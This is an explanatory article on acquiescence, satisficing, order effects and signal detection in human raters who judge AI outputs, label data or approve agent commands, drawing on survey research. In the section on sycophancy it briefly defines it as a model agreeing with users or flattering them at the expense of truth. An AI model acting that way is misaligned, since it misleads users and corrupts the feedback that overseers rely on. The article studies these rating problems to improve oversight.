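# Acquiescence and response-set bias in human raters of AI outputs

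## How people judge AI outputs and how their answers can be biased

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes", "agree" or "correct" whatever the content of the question. It is one kind of response set, a habit of answering that does not depend on what is being judged. Another is always choosing the middle of a scale. Psychologists were describing acquiescence in true-false tests by the early 1940s, and survey researchers have argued ever since about how much it distorts results.

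People who judge the output of AI systems now answer the same kinds of question. Contractors compare and score chatbot answers, annotators correct labels that a model has drafted, and programmers decide whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer on its own) may run a command. Their answers train later models or stop bad actions, so their answering habits can have consequences well beyond the questionnaire. If most outputs are good, a rater who has just passed thirty in a row may also be more likely to miss a flaw in the thirty-first. Several mechanisms could cause this, and at least one would have the opposite effect.

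### Four forms of judgment

In the most common form of rating for chatbot training, the rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater can't choose a tie. Both scales only compare the two responses, which may both contain mistakes.

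Raters also score responses one by one, often from 1 to 5. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer are a two-point version of this scale. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of paid raters for an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked the same outputs yes or no for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and unreasonable refusals. The raters scored each output separately but saw two at a time, so they could still compare them.

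To save time and money, annotation teams have people check answers that an AI has already proposed, an arrangement known as pre-annotation. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value for a particular year and type of emission, followed by the words "according to the AI. Is this correct?" Participants chose "Correct" or "Incorrect", and some also had to supply the right value if they chose "Incorrect". The researchers had written the supposed AI suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

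With an approval prompt, a person judges an action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), users on the default setting of its programming agent, Claude Code, had to approve every file the agent wrote and every shell command it ran. From August, Anthropic moved new sessions on several plans to an automated check, unless users had chosen another default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Manual approval returns if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Fewer routine commands now reach a person, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

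### From answers to a trained model

Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they use human preferences as a stand-in. They collect many judgments and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. Much of the detail in the raters' original answers is gone by this point. Lambert notes that developers have reduced even preferences given on an eight-point scale to a record of which response won. In that record, a response that won on its merits looks the same as one that won because the rater always favours the left-hand side.

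Labels that people have checked affect a model more directly, because the corrected dataset can itself be used as training data. Any wrong label the checker missed is then treated as correct. A user's answer to an approval prompt matters even without training, because the agent will run a destructive command if the user allows it.

### The biases, with examples

*Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes acquiescence as being more likely to answer True, Agree and Yes than False, Disagree or No. That works for a balanced survey but needs qualifying for AI rating, because someone who answers "Correct" ninety times in a hundred may simply have seen ninety correct outputs. Only the excess is acquiescence, meaning the "Correct" answers the rater would have given whether or not the output was correct. For example, a rater is acquiescing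 if they click "Correct" because they can't tell whether a summary matches the article. A rater who gives every response 4 out of 5 shows a different kind of response set. A rater choosing between two responses has no "yes" to favor, but may still have a habit of picking the first one.

Satisficing means giving the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. It is a possible cause of acquiescence more than an alternative to it. Survey researchers distinguish a weak form, in which people go through all the steps of answering but carelessly, from a strong form, in which they don't search for information or make a judgment at all. A rater who skims a medical answer and scores it on how fluently it reads is satisficing. Hosking and colleagues expected this shortcut because fluency is obvious at a glance, while factual accuracy takes work to check. The layout of a task can also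 encourage satisficing. In the emissions task, choosing "Correct" took one click, while choosing "Incorrect" could also mean finding and typing another number. A rater who wanted to save effort therefore had a reason to approve, even without a preference for saying "yes".

Researchers have also proposed social explanations for acquiescence, mainly politeness and deference to a higher-status interviewer. These probably matter less for a rater filling in a web form alone, although the rater may still assume that the company running the task expects agreement.

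The remaining biases involve order or frequency. A question-order effect is a change in answers caused by which question came first. For example, a rater who has just listed a response's factual errors may give it a lower overall score than one who scored it before looking for errors. Assimilation is a shift towards the items just judged, as when a middling response gets "good" after five that deserved it. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) similarly warns that recent use of a label can affect the chance of assigning it again. Contrast is a shift away from the items just judged, as when a middling response looks poor after five excellent ones. Serial dependence is the measurable influence of the previous item or answer on the current one, in either direction.

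The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, trace the research to medical imaging and airport baggage screening, where well under one case in a hundred may contain a target. The AI equivalent would be a code reviewer who catches a certain kind of bug when half the changes contain it but misses it when only one in fifty does.

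These explanations make different predictions about how often raters will miss a flawed output that follows a run of good ones. A constant habit of saying "yes" would make the flaw as easy to miss on the third item as on the three-hundredth. Assimilation would make it easier to miss, and contrast would make it easier to notice. The prevalence effect would also increase misses, but because raters expect flaws to be rare, an expectation that need not depend on the last few items. The vigilance decrement, the decline in performance as people monitor for rare targets over a long stretch, could increase misses late in a session even if the preceding outputs had been bad. A higher miss rate after an hour of good outputs is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. A cleaner experiment would keep the flawed output in the same position and vary the quality of the outputs before it.

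### Misses, false alarms and the rater's threshold

Suppose a rater reviews 100 outputs, of which 10 are flawed, and has to flag the flawed ones. The invented figures below show the four possible outcomes.

| Rater's decision | Flawed outputs (10) | Good outputs (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the output | 7 hits | 9 false alarms |
| Passes the output | 3 misses | 81 correct rejections |

A hit is a flawed output that the rater flags, and a miss is one that the rater passes as good. A false alarm is a good output that the rater flags as flawed, and a correct rejection is one that the rater passes. Beck and colleagues call misses undercorrection and false alarms overcorrection. They divide misses by the number of flawed outputs and false alarms by the number of good outputs. In the example, the miss rate is 30% (3 of 10 flawed outputs) and the false-alarm rate is 10% (9 of 90 good outputs).

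The rater judged 88 of the 100 outputs correctly, so accuracy is 88%. A rater who approves everything without reading it gets all 90 good outputs right and all 10 flawed ones wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. This second rater scores higher despite missing all the flaws, seven of which the first rater caught. Accuracy can be a reasonable summary when half the outputs are flawed, but it is a poor one when few are.

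Counting hits alone is not much better, since a rater could catch every flaw by flagging everything. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain the standard remedy, signal detection theory, in *Beyond detection rate*. In this theory, each output gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed outputs give more on average, but some good outputs look more suspicious than some flawed ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, or how well the rater can tell the groups apart. The criterion is how much evidence the rater requires before flagging an output.

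Both quantities can be calculated from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*. Let *z* convert a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* applies the first formula to people judging whether sentences are acceptable, a task similar to judging whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. For the rater in the table, *z*(0.70) is about 0.52 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28, so sensitivity is about 1.8 and the criterion is about 0.4. A positive criterion means the rater leans towards passing outputs, and a negative one means the rater leans towards flagging them.

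Suppose this rater later reviews another 100 outputs with the same mix and catches only 4 of the 10 flaws. If false alarms have also dropped, from 9 to 2, sensitivity is still about 1.8 but the criterion has risen to about 1.1. The rater can tell flawed from good outputs about as well as before but is more reluctant to flag. Accuracy has risen to 92%, even though misses have doubled from 3 to 6. If the rater instead catches 5 flaws and raises 18 false alarms, the criterion is about where it started, at 0.4, but sensitivity has fallen by more than half, to about 0.8.

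A rater who is reluctant to report flaws might respond to different instructions, whereas one who can no longer see them probably needs more time, a break or better tools. Caruso and colleagues report that the prevalence effect comes more from shifts in the criterion than from losses of sensitivity. Such a shift can be appropriate, because the best criterion depends on how common flaws are and how much harm each kind of error does.

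Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that if false alarms start out close to zero, they have no room to fall, and researchers can no longer tell a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. This is a problem for studies of AI review, where people may flag very little to begin with. In the extreme case, a rater who approves everything has no hits and no false alarms, so the formulas give no usable value, and researchers cannot tell from the record whether the rater was unable to see the flaws or never looked.

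### Which way a "yes" bias pushes

Whether yes-saying leads to misses or false alarms depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a rater is sure about 80 of 100 outputs, cannot decide about the other 20, and says "yes" when in doubt. Of those 20, 2 are flawed and 18 are good. If the question is "Is this correct?", the rater misses the 2 flawed outputs and raises no false alarms. If it is "Does this contain an error?", the rater catches both flawed outputs but also wrongly flags the 18 good ones. An approval prompt works like the first question, since "yes" lets the action through.

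There are eighteen false alarms and two misses because most outputs are good. The misses could still be worse, since they could leave a wrong dose in a medical summary, while the false alarms waste a reviewer's time.

Hosking and colleagues asked raters whether specific errors were present, so a bias toward "yes" would by itself have made them report too many. Yet compared with the researchers' own careful annotations, the raters reported too few factual errors, especially in confidently worded responses. If they had a "yes" bias, something stronger must have counteracted it, perhaps the effort of checking or the persuasiveness of a confident tone. The experiment had no matching questions with reversed wording, so it cannot separate a "yes" bias from whatever counteracted it.

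### Sycophancy and automation bias

Acquiescence is easy to confuse with sycophancy. Lambert defines sycophancy as a model agreeing too readily with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, at the expense of the truth. In acquiescence, the rater agrees with the rating prompt. A rater who picks the more flattering of two responses may be encouraging sycophancy without acquiescing, because they are reacting to what the response says. Whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers is an open question in preference collection, since that person may reward a model for agreeing with them.

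Automation bias is deference to a machine because it is a machine. Beck and colleagues describe it as over-reliance on automated decisions and contrast it with algorithmic aversion, the distrust of a recommendation because an algorithm made it. Given the wording of their task, either automation bias or acquiescence could explain why a participant wrongly accepted a figure "according to the AI". The participant might have trusted the AI or accepted the same figure from anyone. Changing only the stated source, to a human colleague, would test for automation bias. Keeping the AI as the source but asking "Is this wrong?" would test for acquiescence, because a rater who trusts the AI should answer "no", while a habitual yes-sayer would still answer "yes".

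## Survey experiments on yes-saying and on reversed questions

A single question can't reveal yes-saying, because if 60% of people agree that the courts are too lenient, everyone who agreed may believe it. Survey researchers test for it with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different version of the question. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, illustrate this with two statements about crime. Half the sample hears that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, and the other half hears the opposite. Random halves should hold much the same opinions, so the share agreeing with the first statement should equal the share disagreeing with the second, and any surplus of agreement comes from the wording.

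Some experiments give the second group a forced choice between the two views, which leaves nothing to say "yes" to. The best-known example comes from a textbook by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a large US survey, asked half its respondents whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than women, and 47.0% did. The other half could say that men were better suited, that women were, or that the two were equal, and 33.1% chose men, according to the figures HuffPost quotes from the book. University of Michigan researchers repeated the experiment three times by 1976 and found that 44% to 46% agreed with the statement, while 33% to 38% chose men in the forced choice.

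Yes-saying may not explain all of that gap. The forced choice included an "equally suited" option, which someone who leaned only slightly towards men could have chosen.

In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) average the results of many such experiments. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement and 42% disagreed with its opposite. In eight studies, agreement with a statement was 14 points higher than support when a forced-choice question offered the same view. In seven studies, 22% of respondents agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. They put the overall effect at about 10%.

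The gap between 52% and 42% and the gap between 22% and 10% both measure the share of people who said "yes" to a statement and its opposite minus the share who said "no" to both. The second gap is this difference by definition. The first equals it because people who agreed with the statement and rejected its opposite are counted in both the 52% and the 42%, so subtracting cancels them out. The gaps, 10 points and 12 points, are close for different sets of studies. Because they are net figures, they understate how many people contradicted themselves, which was about a third of respondents (22% plus 10%).

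Yes-saying varies a lot between questions. Saris and colleagues interviewed more than 500 voters near Amsterdam around the Dutch election of 1998. In one half of the sample, 91% agreed that it is important for many citizens to vote, and in the other half 93% disagreed that it is not important, so there was no sign of yes-saying. On a question about shame, however, 45% strongly agreed that they would not be ashamed to admit abstaining without a good reason, but only 33% rejected the opposite statement. Most people probably have a settled view on whether voting matters, and fewer have thought about how ashamed they would feel.

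This makes it risky to apply the same correction to every question. HuffPost quotes Josh Pasek, then a graduate student at Stanford, who mentally subtracted 15 points from every "yes" when he read a poll of Republicans. On the Dutch question about the importance of voting, the same correction would have turned an accurate 91% into 76%.

### Why people say yes

One explanation, which has some support, is that some people are habitual yes-sayers. Krosnick and Presser report that people who agree a lot with one set of statements tend to agree with others, with an average reliability of 0.65 across 29 studies (1 would be perfect consistency). The tendency also persists over time, with a correlation with itself of about 0.75 after one month and 0.67 after four months, but only 0.35 after four years. But yes-saying also rises when a question is difficult, when people are tired from answering many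 earlier ones, and when the interview is by telephone instead of face to face, none of which a fixed personality trait would predict.

The evidence for the social explanations, politeness and deference, is mixed. People with lower social status and less education agree more often, as the deference account predicts. But Krosnick and Presser also list studies in which yes-saying was more common among people who cared less about making a good impression, which is odd if people say yes to please.

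Krosnick and Presser favor satisficing as the explanation because it can account for all of these patterns. Respondents are more tempted to accept whatever a question proposes when it is difficult or they are tired. If the theory is right, easier questions and more motivated respondents should reduce yes-saying, but as of 2009 Krosnick and Presser knew of no evidence that either does.

The fourth explanation is confirmation bias, which Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert describe in *Reversed Item Bias* as a memory search that favors evidence for whatever the question mentions. People tend to remember parties when asked whether they are extraverted, and quiet evenings when asked whether they are introverted. Their answers honestly reflect what came to mind, so this isn't empty agreement, but those memories are a one-sided sample. Similarly, a rater asked whether a figure in an AI output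 is correct might find the number in the wrong column of the source document and stop looking.

A split-ballot experiment that asks each person one question can't separate a biased memory search from acquiescence, since both raise agreement. Asking each person both versions of the question can separate them. Someone who agrees that they are talkative and also that they are quiet is either acquiescing or not paying attention. If people answer consistently but seem more talkative when the statement about being talkative comes first, a biased memory search is more likely.

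Weijters and colleagues tried this with 306 British adults, who responded to four statements about self-esteem, and 595 American adults, who responded to six about optimism. They estimated each person's general tendency to agree from responses to unrelated statements. Inconsistent answers to opposite statements accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores in the first study and 8% in the second. The general tendency to agree explained only a small part of this. Starting with a reversed statement slightly lowered reported self-esteem but had no effect on optimism. The evidence for a biased memory search is therefore weak, at least for questions about oneself, where people may already know what they think.

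### Is acquiescence a myth?

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer published "The great response-style myth". *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (Ray, 2005) recounts that critics like Rorer relied mainly on the finding that different measures of acquiescence often barely correlate. If a person scores as a yes-sayer on one test but not on another, there may be no general style to measure. In 1967 Milton Rokeach raised another objection, that people who agree with two supposedly opposite statements may mean both answers, because they don't see the statements as opposites.

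Ray replies that the measures sometimes correlate and that nobody has found a good way to predict when, so it is safer to include reversed statements every time. Ray also argues, against Rokeach, that agreement with both a statement and its reversal is a problem whatever the cause. Either people are answering without regard to content, or the researcher has failed to write opposites. A questionnaire with every statement in the same direction would hide both faults.

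Ray's own data provide modest support. In 1972, a group of 177 Australian students answered a 36-item dogmatism scale with statements worded in both directions. Third-year students treated the two kinds of statement more like opposites than first-years did (a correlation of −0.51, against −0.34), but the scale's internal consistency was lower among third-years (0.72, against 0.83). A decline in yes-saying explains this pattern better than more settled opinions, which should have strengthened both figures. Yes-saying makes answers to statements worded in the same direction look artificially consistent, so less of it would lower internal consistency. However, each year group had only 51 to 74 students, and the drop in internal consistency was not statistically significant.

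The original definition of acquiescence may explain Rorer's weak correlations. According to *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (Messick, 1966), psychologists first described it as a tendency to agree with items people don't know how to answer. *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles* also reports that response sets matter more when people are less able to answer from the content. Someone who is unsure about trade policy but sure about their own moods would then get very different acquiescence scores on tests of those two subjects, even if yes-saying were real in both.

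The split-ballot results also survive Rorer's objection, because they compare groups and don't depend on anyone having a lasting response style. The objection is stronger against using a personality test to find yes-sayers and adjust their answers. Krosnick and Presser reject that approach too, because the same person will acquiesce more on a hard question late in the session than on an easy one at the start. A company that screened its AI raters with such a test would probably miss much of their acquiescence.

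### The arithmetic of item reversal

Item reversal means asking some questions in the opposite direction, so that "yes" does not always mean approval. Suppose a company splits its raters at random and has both halves judge the same AI answers. One half says "yes" to "The answer is correct" 70% of the time, and the other says "yes" to "The answer contains an error" 45% of the time. If each answer either is correct or contains an error, and everyone responds to the content, the two percentages should add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, so yes-saying has added 15 points to the total.

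To correct the estimate, the company has to decide how to divide those 15 points. The usual assumption is that yes-saying is equally strong on both forms, which makes it 7.5 points on each. Write *Y*₁ for the share saying "yes" to "correct" and *Y*₂ for the share saying "yes" to "contains an error". Then

yes-saying on each form = ½ (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ − 1) = ½ (0.70 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.075

balanced estimate of "correct" = ½ [*Y*₁ + (1 − *Y*₂)] = ½ (0.70 + 0.55) = 0.625

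The balanced estimate is therefore 62.5%, but it depends heavily on the assumption. The right figure would be 55% if all 15 points came from the first form, and 70% if they all came from the second. The two percentages alone aren't enough to determine which is true.

The assumption can fail even in a simple case. If 15% of raters say "yes" to everything and the other 85% judge carefully, the first form's 70% consists of 15 points from yes-sayers and 55 from careful raters. So about 65% of the careful raters (55 out of 85) think the answer is correct. The balanced estimate is lower because it counts each yes-sayer as half a vote for "correct" and half a vote against. Krosnick and Presser make the same complaint about balanced attitude scales, which place yes-sayers near the middle, where most of them probably don't belong.

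The two statements also need to be real opposites. A long answer may reach the right conclusion but get a date wrong, so a careful rater could say "yes" to both "correct" and "contains an error". *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025) notes that a person of average height can sensibly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". Standard statistical models treat those answers as inconsistent. Similarly, a rater who rejects both "This essay is good" and "This essay is bad" may think the essay is mediocre.

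Balancing also corrects only for yes-saying. A rater misled by the confident tone of an incorrect answer will say "yes" to "The answer is correct" and "no" to "The answer contains an error", and will be wrong both times. The 62.5% therefore estimates the share of answers that raters believe are correct, which could be much higher than the share that are.

### The costs of reversed questions

Rensis Likert, who introduced the familiar agree/disagree scale in 1932, recommended wording half the statements so that agreeing with them expresses the opposite attitude. Reversing statements can also make people read more slowly and carefully. But it introduces errors of its own, and researchers still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh them.

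The simplest way to reverse a statement is to add "not", but negative wording makes people slower and less accurate. Saris and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people judging statements about numbers as true or false made errors on 35% of statements containing "not" and 2% of those without it. In a 1918 study, people took 1.7 seconds to answer a plain question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with two. The Dutch voters' answers also contained more random error when statements included "not", and the difference was clear for two of the three topics. For AI ratings, "The answer contains an error" is therefore a better reversal than "The answer is not correct".

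A statement without a negation can still cause wrong answers if it points the other way from its neighbors. In *Misresponse to survey questions*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters distinguish errors caused by a negation, by an opposite term ("sad" for "happy"), and by a change of direction. *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* (2008) reports that across four experiments and a set of published data, people answered regular and reversed items on the same side of the scale about 20% of the time.

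Inattention probably causes some of this. After several similar statements, people may decide they know what the questionnaire is about and stop reading closely. Weijters and colleagues tested this by arranging the statements in three ways. Some people saw a block in one direction followed by a block in the other, some saw the directions alternate, and some saw the statements scattered among unrelated ones. In the self-esteem study, after accounting for people's general tendency to agree, the remaining inconsistency had a variance of 0.37 with blocks, 0.17 with alternation and 0.10 with scattering.

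That result resembles the problem of a flawed output after a run of good ones, since people seem to carry an expectation forward and miss the change. The resemblance is limited because the direction of the question changed, not the quality of the thing being judged. The optimism study also did not confirm the explanation. People who failed an attention check gave more inconsistent answers, but the arrangement did not change this effect, and only 4.2% of participants failed the check. Weijters and colleagues still advise against placing a reversed item after a long list of regular ones. The same advice makes sense for a rating form with nine questions about strengths and a tenth about errors.

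Mixing positive and reversed items can make a scale less reliable. Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, gave 374 people a self-efficacy test in three forms, with positive items, reversed items and a combination. The combined form was less reliable. They describe a dilemma, because people may tend to agree regardless of content when all items are positive, but may understand items differently when the directions are mixed. They also warn that language skills may matter, which is relevant to rating companies whose contractors work in a second language.

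*To be Direct or not* reports a similar result from 1,419 adults who answered a scale measuring grit. The all-positive and all-negative versions worked better than the mixed ones, and the researchers advise against mixing. Average scores were the same in every version, so yes-saying can't have shifted the averages much on that scale. Weijters and Baumgartner reviewed the same kinds of problem in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, but concluded that researchers should keep using reversed items, with care.

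A company collecting AI ratings can avoid much of the difficulty of mixing question directions by randomly assigning some raters to answer only "Is this correct?" and others to answer only "Does this contain an error?" No rater has to switch direction partway through, and the company can still calculate the balanced estimate, but it can't see which individuals contradict themselves.

### Questions with no "yes" in them

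Krosnick and Presser recommend replacing agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions, wherever possible, with questions that ask directly about the quality of interest and have answer options written for them. Instead of agreeing or disagreeing with "My health is excellent", people would rate their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Similarly, a rater could report whether a summary has no factual errors, one, or several.

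Saris and colleagues argue that asking people directly about the thing being measured is easier for them, and less prone to yes-saying, than asking whether they agree with a statement. To respond to "I am generally a happy person", people work out how often they are happy, then translate that into a degree of agreement. The translation can go wrong. One person may disagree because they are usually unhappy, and another because they are always happy and find "generally" too weak.

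In the Dutch survey, everyone answered agree/disagree questions before the election and questions with specific options on the same topics afterwards, so the two formats can be compared directly. The table shows estimated reliability, the share of variation in answers that is not random error.

| Topic | Specific options | Agree/disagree without "not" | Agree/disagree with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
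| Importance of many citizens voting | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Shame at admitting to not voting | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

These are large differences, but a third topic had very low reliability in every format. People also always answered the questions with specific options second, after the election, when they had already thought about the subject once. Earlier comparisons were mixed, and several found a small advantage for agree/disagree questions. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) later returned to the comparison in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has since adopted specific options.

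Specific options and forced choices don't fully remove response sets. Krosnick and Presser find that people reading a list of options tend to favor the early ones because they stop at the first that seems acceptable. Reversing the order for half the respondents balances this out on average. They also cite a 1999 study in which removing the midpoint of a scale led people to pick one of the two neighboring points at random. The eight-point preference scale for chatbot responses has no midpoint, so some of the weak preferences recorded on it may be ties.

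### Estimating acquiescence with a statistical model

If a questionnaire already contains items in both directions, researchers can try to separate yes-saying from opinion afterwards. Let *y* be person *i*'s answer to item *j*, on a scale from disagree to agree. The model is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the item's average, *t* is the opinion or trait the scale is supposed to measure, *a* is the person's tendency to agree, and *e* is random error. The weight *b* is positive for regular items and negative for reversed ones, while *a* raises the answer to every item equally.

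Suppose for simplicity that *b* is always 1 or −1 and that *t* and *a* are unrelated. Two regular items have a covariance of Var(*t*) + Var(*a*), and a regular item and a reversed one have a covariance of −Var(*t*) + Var(*a*). If the observed values are 0.5 and −0.3, adding them gives 2 Var(*a*) = 0.2, so the variance of yes-saying is 0.1 and the variance of the trait is 0.4. With regular items alone, the researcher would see only the 0.5 and might attribute all of it to the trait.

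Weijters and colleagues explain that this is a special case of a model that Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman proposed in 2006, in which each person has their own baseline. In 2000, Billiet and McClendon applied a common agreement factor to several topics at once. Covering several topics lets the researcher drop the assumption that yes-saying affects every item equally.

The model captures whatever makes people give similar answers to opposite items, which may not be acquiescence. Carelessness can have this effect, as can a moderate opinion that leads someone to reject both extremes. Weijters and colleagues therefore added separate measures of agreement and attention, but these still left much of the inconsistency unexplained. To use the basic model, AI rating forms would need some reversed questions, and each rater would have to answer several questions.

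### Checking facts instead of giving opinions

Most of this research concerns attitudes and personality, where nobody knows the right answer. Much AI rating involves questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a figure matches the source.

Yes-saying also affects questions that have a right answer. *Response Sets* lists ability and achievement tests among the places researchers have found response sets. Krosnick and Presser report that people are much more likely to get a yes/no factual question right when the correct answer is "yes". This is probably the most useful survey finding for AI review, because the right answer to "Is this correct?" is "no" for every flawed output.

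Difficulty and fatigue should also increase yes-saying among raters of AI outputs. If people say "yes" when they can't work out an answer, they will do so most with outputs that are hard to check, such as a long proof or a summary of an unfamiliar field. Yes-saying from fatigue is another possible reason, besides the vigilance decrement, for misses to rise late in a session.

The average effect of about 10% is much less likely to carry over to ratings of AI outputs. It comes mainly from opinion questions, and in the Dutch survey the effect varied widely within a single interview. A programmer checking a familiar function, for example, may show no yes-saying.

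The advice to omit "don't know" options probably shouldn't carry over to rating AI outputs either. Krosnick and Presser cite a survey on nuclear power in which 15% chose "don't know" when offered it, while only 3% to 4% gave no opinion on later questions without that option. The later answers helped predict how people voted in a referendum, so many who had said "don't know" evidently did have an opinion. But a rater who can't open the source document has no undisclosed knowledge of it, so removing "can't tell" from the form would only produce a guess, and perhaps a "yes".

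Known answers also make yes-saying easier to measure. Suppose a company shows the same known flaws to two random groups of raters. Those asked "Is this correct?" miss 40% of the flaws, and those asked "Does this contain an error?" miss 25%. The wording accounts for the 15-point difference. Repeating the test with outputs known to be good would show how many false alarms the second wording adds. The company could choose between the two wordings without assuming that yes-saying is equally strong on both.

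### Language models as stand-ins for raters

Testing a rating form on language models that simulate human raters would be cheaper than testing it on people, but it works only if the models share human answering habits. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, on nine tasks using legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions were yes-or-no questions: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

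In English, the simple yes/no wording moved the models toward "no", the opposite of the yes-saying seen in people. With the neutral wording, GPT-4o chose the second option (the equivalent of "Void") for 1,265 of 3,394 questions. With the yes/no wording, it answered "no" 2,145 times. All five models shifted toward "no", by 31% to 203%. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

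Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The published counts don't fully support this conclusion for the "disagree" question. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to that question with how often a model chose the second option under the neutral wording. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. The smaller Llama model chose the first option 2,915 times under the neutral wording but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times. Measured this way, all five models said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. A tendency to reject the proposed judgment explains the English results at least as well as a bias toward the word "no" does.

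Newer evidence suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 English questions about what follows from statements containing words like "probably" and "might". Most models had a fixed preference, some for "yes" and some for "no". Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right and its accuracy on questions where "no" was right. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, as would a human rater who approves everything. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

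A simulated trial could therefore mislead a company about its own rating form. People who say "yes" too readily will pass too many flawed outputs when asked "Is this correct?" A simulated rater that leans towards "no" will reject too many good ones, making the question look strict when it is lenient. Switching to a model that leans towards "yes" might bring the totals closer to those of human raters, but the company still wouldn't know how much real raters acquiesce or which outputs they would wrongly approve.

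## Annotation experiments on the order of questions and items

In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back to their own countries. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked whether a country like Russia should let in American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), who recount the experiment in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, think people wanted to be even-handed and found it awkward to refuse the other side's reporters a right they had just claimed for their own.

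This kind of consistency produces assimilation, pulling the second answer towards the first. In a 1947 experiment, 23% of Americans would let labor unions contribute to political campaigns when that question came first, but only 16% when it followed the same question about businesses. Support for contributions by businesses rose from 14% to 24% when the question about unions came first. A rater of chatbot answers could feel similar pressure. After accepting a refusal to joke about one party's leader, the rater may accept a refusal to joke about the other's, even if the guidelines allow the joke.

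An earlier question can also push answers to a later one away from the earlier answer. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children, but only 48.1% did when asked just after a question about abortion for a serious defect in the baby. One explanation is contrast, in which a weaker reason seems even weaker next to a strong one. Another is subtraction, in which people assume the second question excludes the case they have just discussed.

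Stark and colleagues repeated these experiments between 2013 and 2015 with 25,640 people in 12 countries. Even-handedness held up well as an explanation. Support for contributions by businesses rose by 4 to 6 points in the four countries where people, like Americans in 1947, were otherwise more willing to accept contributions from unions. The abortion effect reached 21 points in Germany, but it was also about 10 points in Denmark and Norway, where people supported the two grounds for abortion about equally. Neither contrast nor subtraction predicts an effect in those two countries. The abortion effect is easy to reproduce, but its cause is still unclear after 35 years.

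### Two questions about the same tweet

The closest experiments on data labeling use tweets written by people, not AI outputs, but the work is similar because raters read a short text, decide whether something is wrong with it, and go on to the next. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) had 1,007 raters label 20 tweets each to test whether the structure of the task changes how many tweets they mark as hate speech or offensive language. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Annotation Sensitivity*.

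| Arrangement | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen for both | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The gap may not be purely an order effect, because the two arrangements also differed in which raters saw the second question. According to Eckman, Beck and colleagues in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, raters who started with hate speech saw the question about offensive language only if they answered "no", while raters who started with offensive language saw the question about hate speech only if they answered "yes". A rater who thought a tweet was hateful but not offensive could therefore report hate speech only in the first arrangement.

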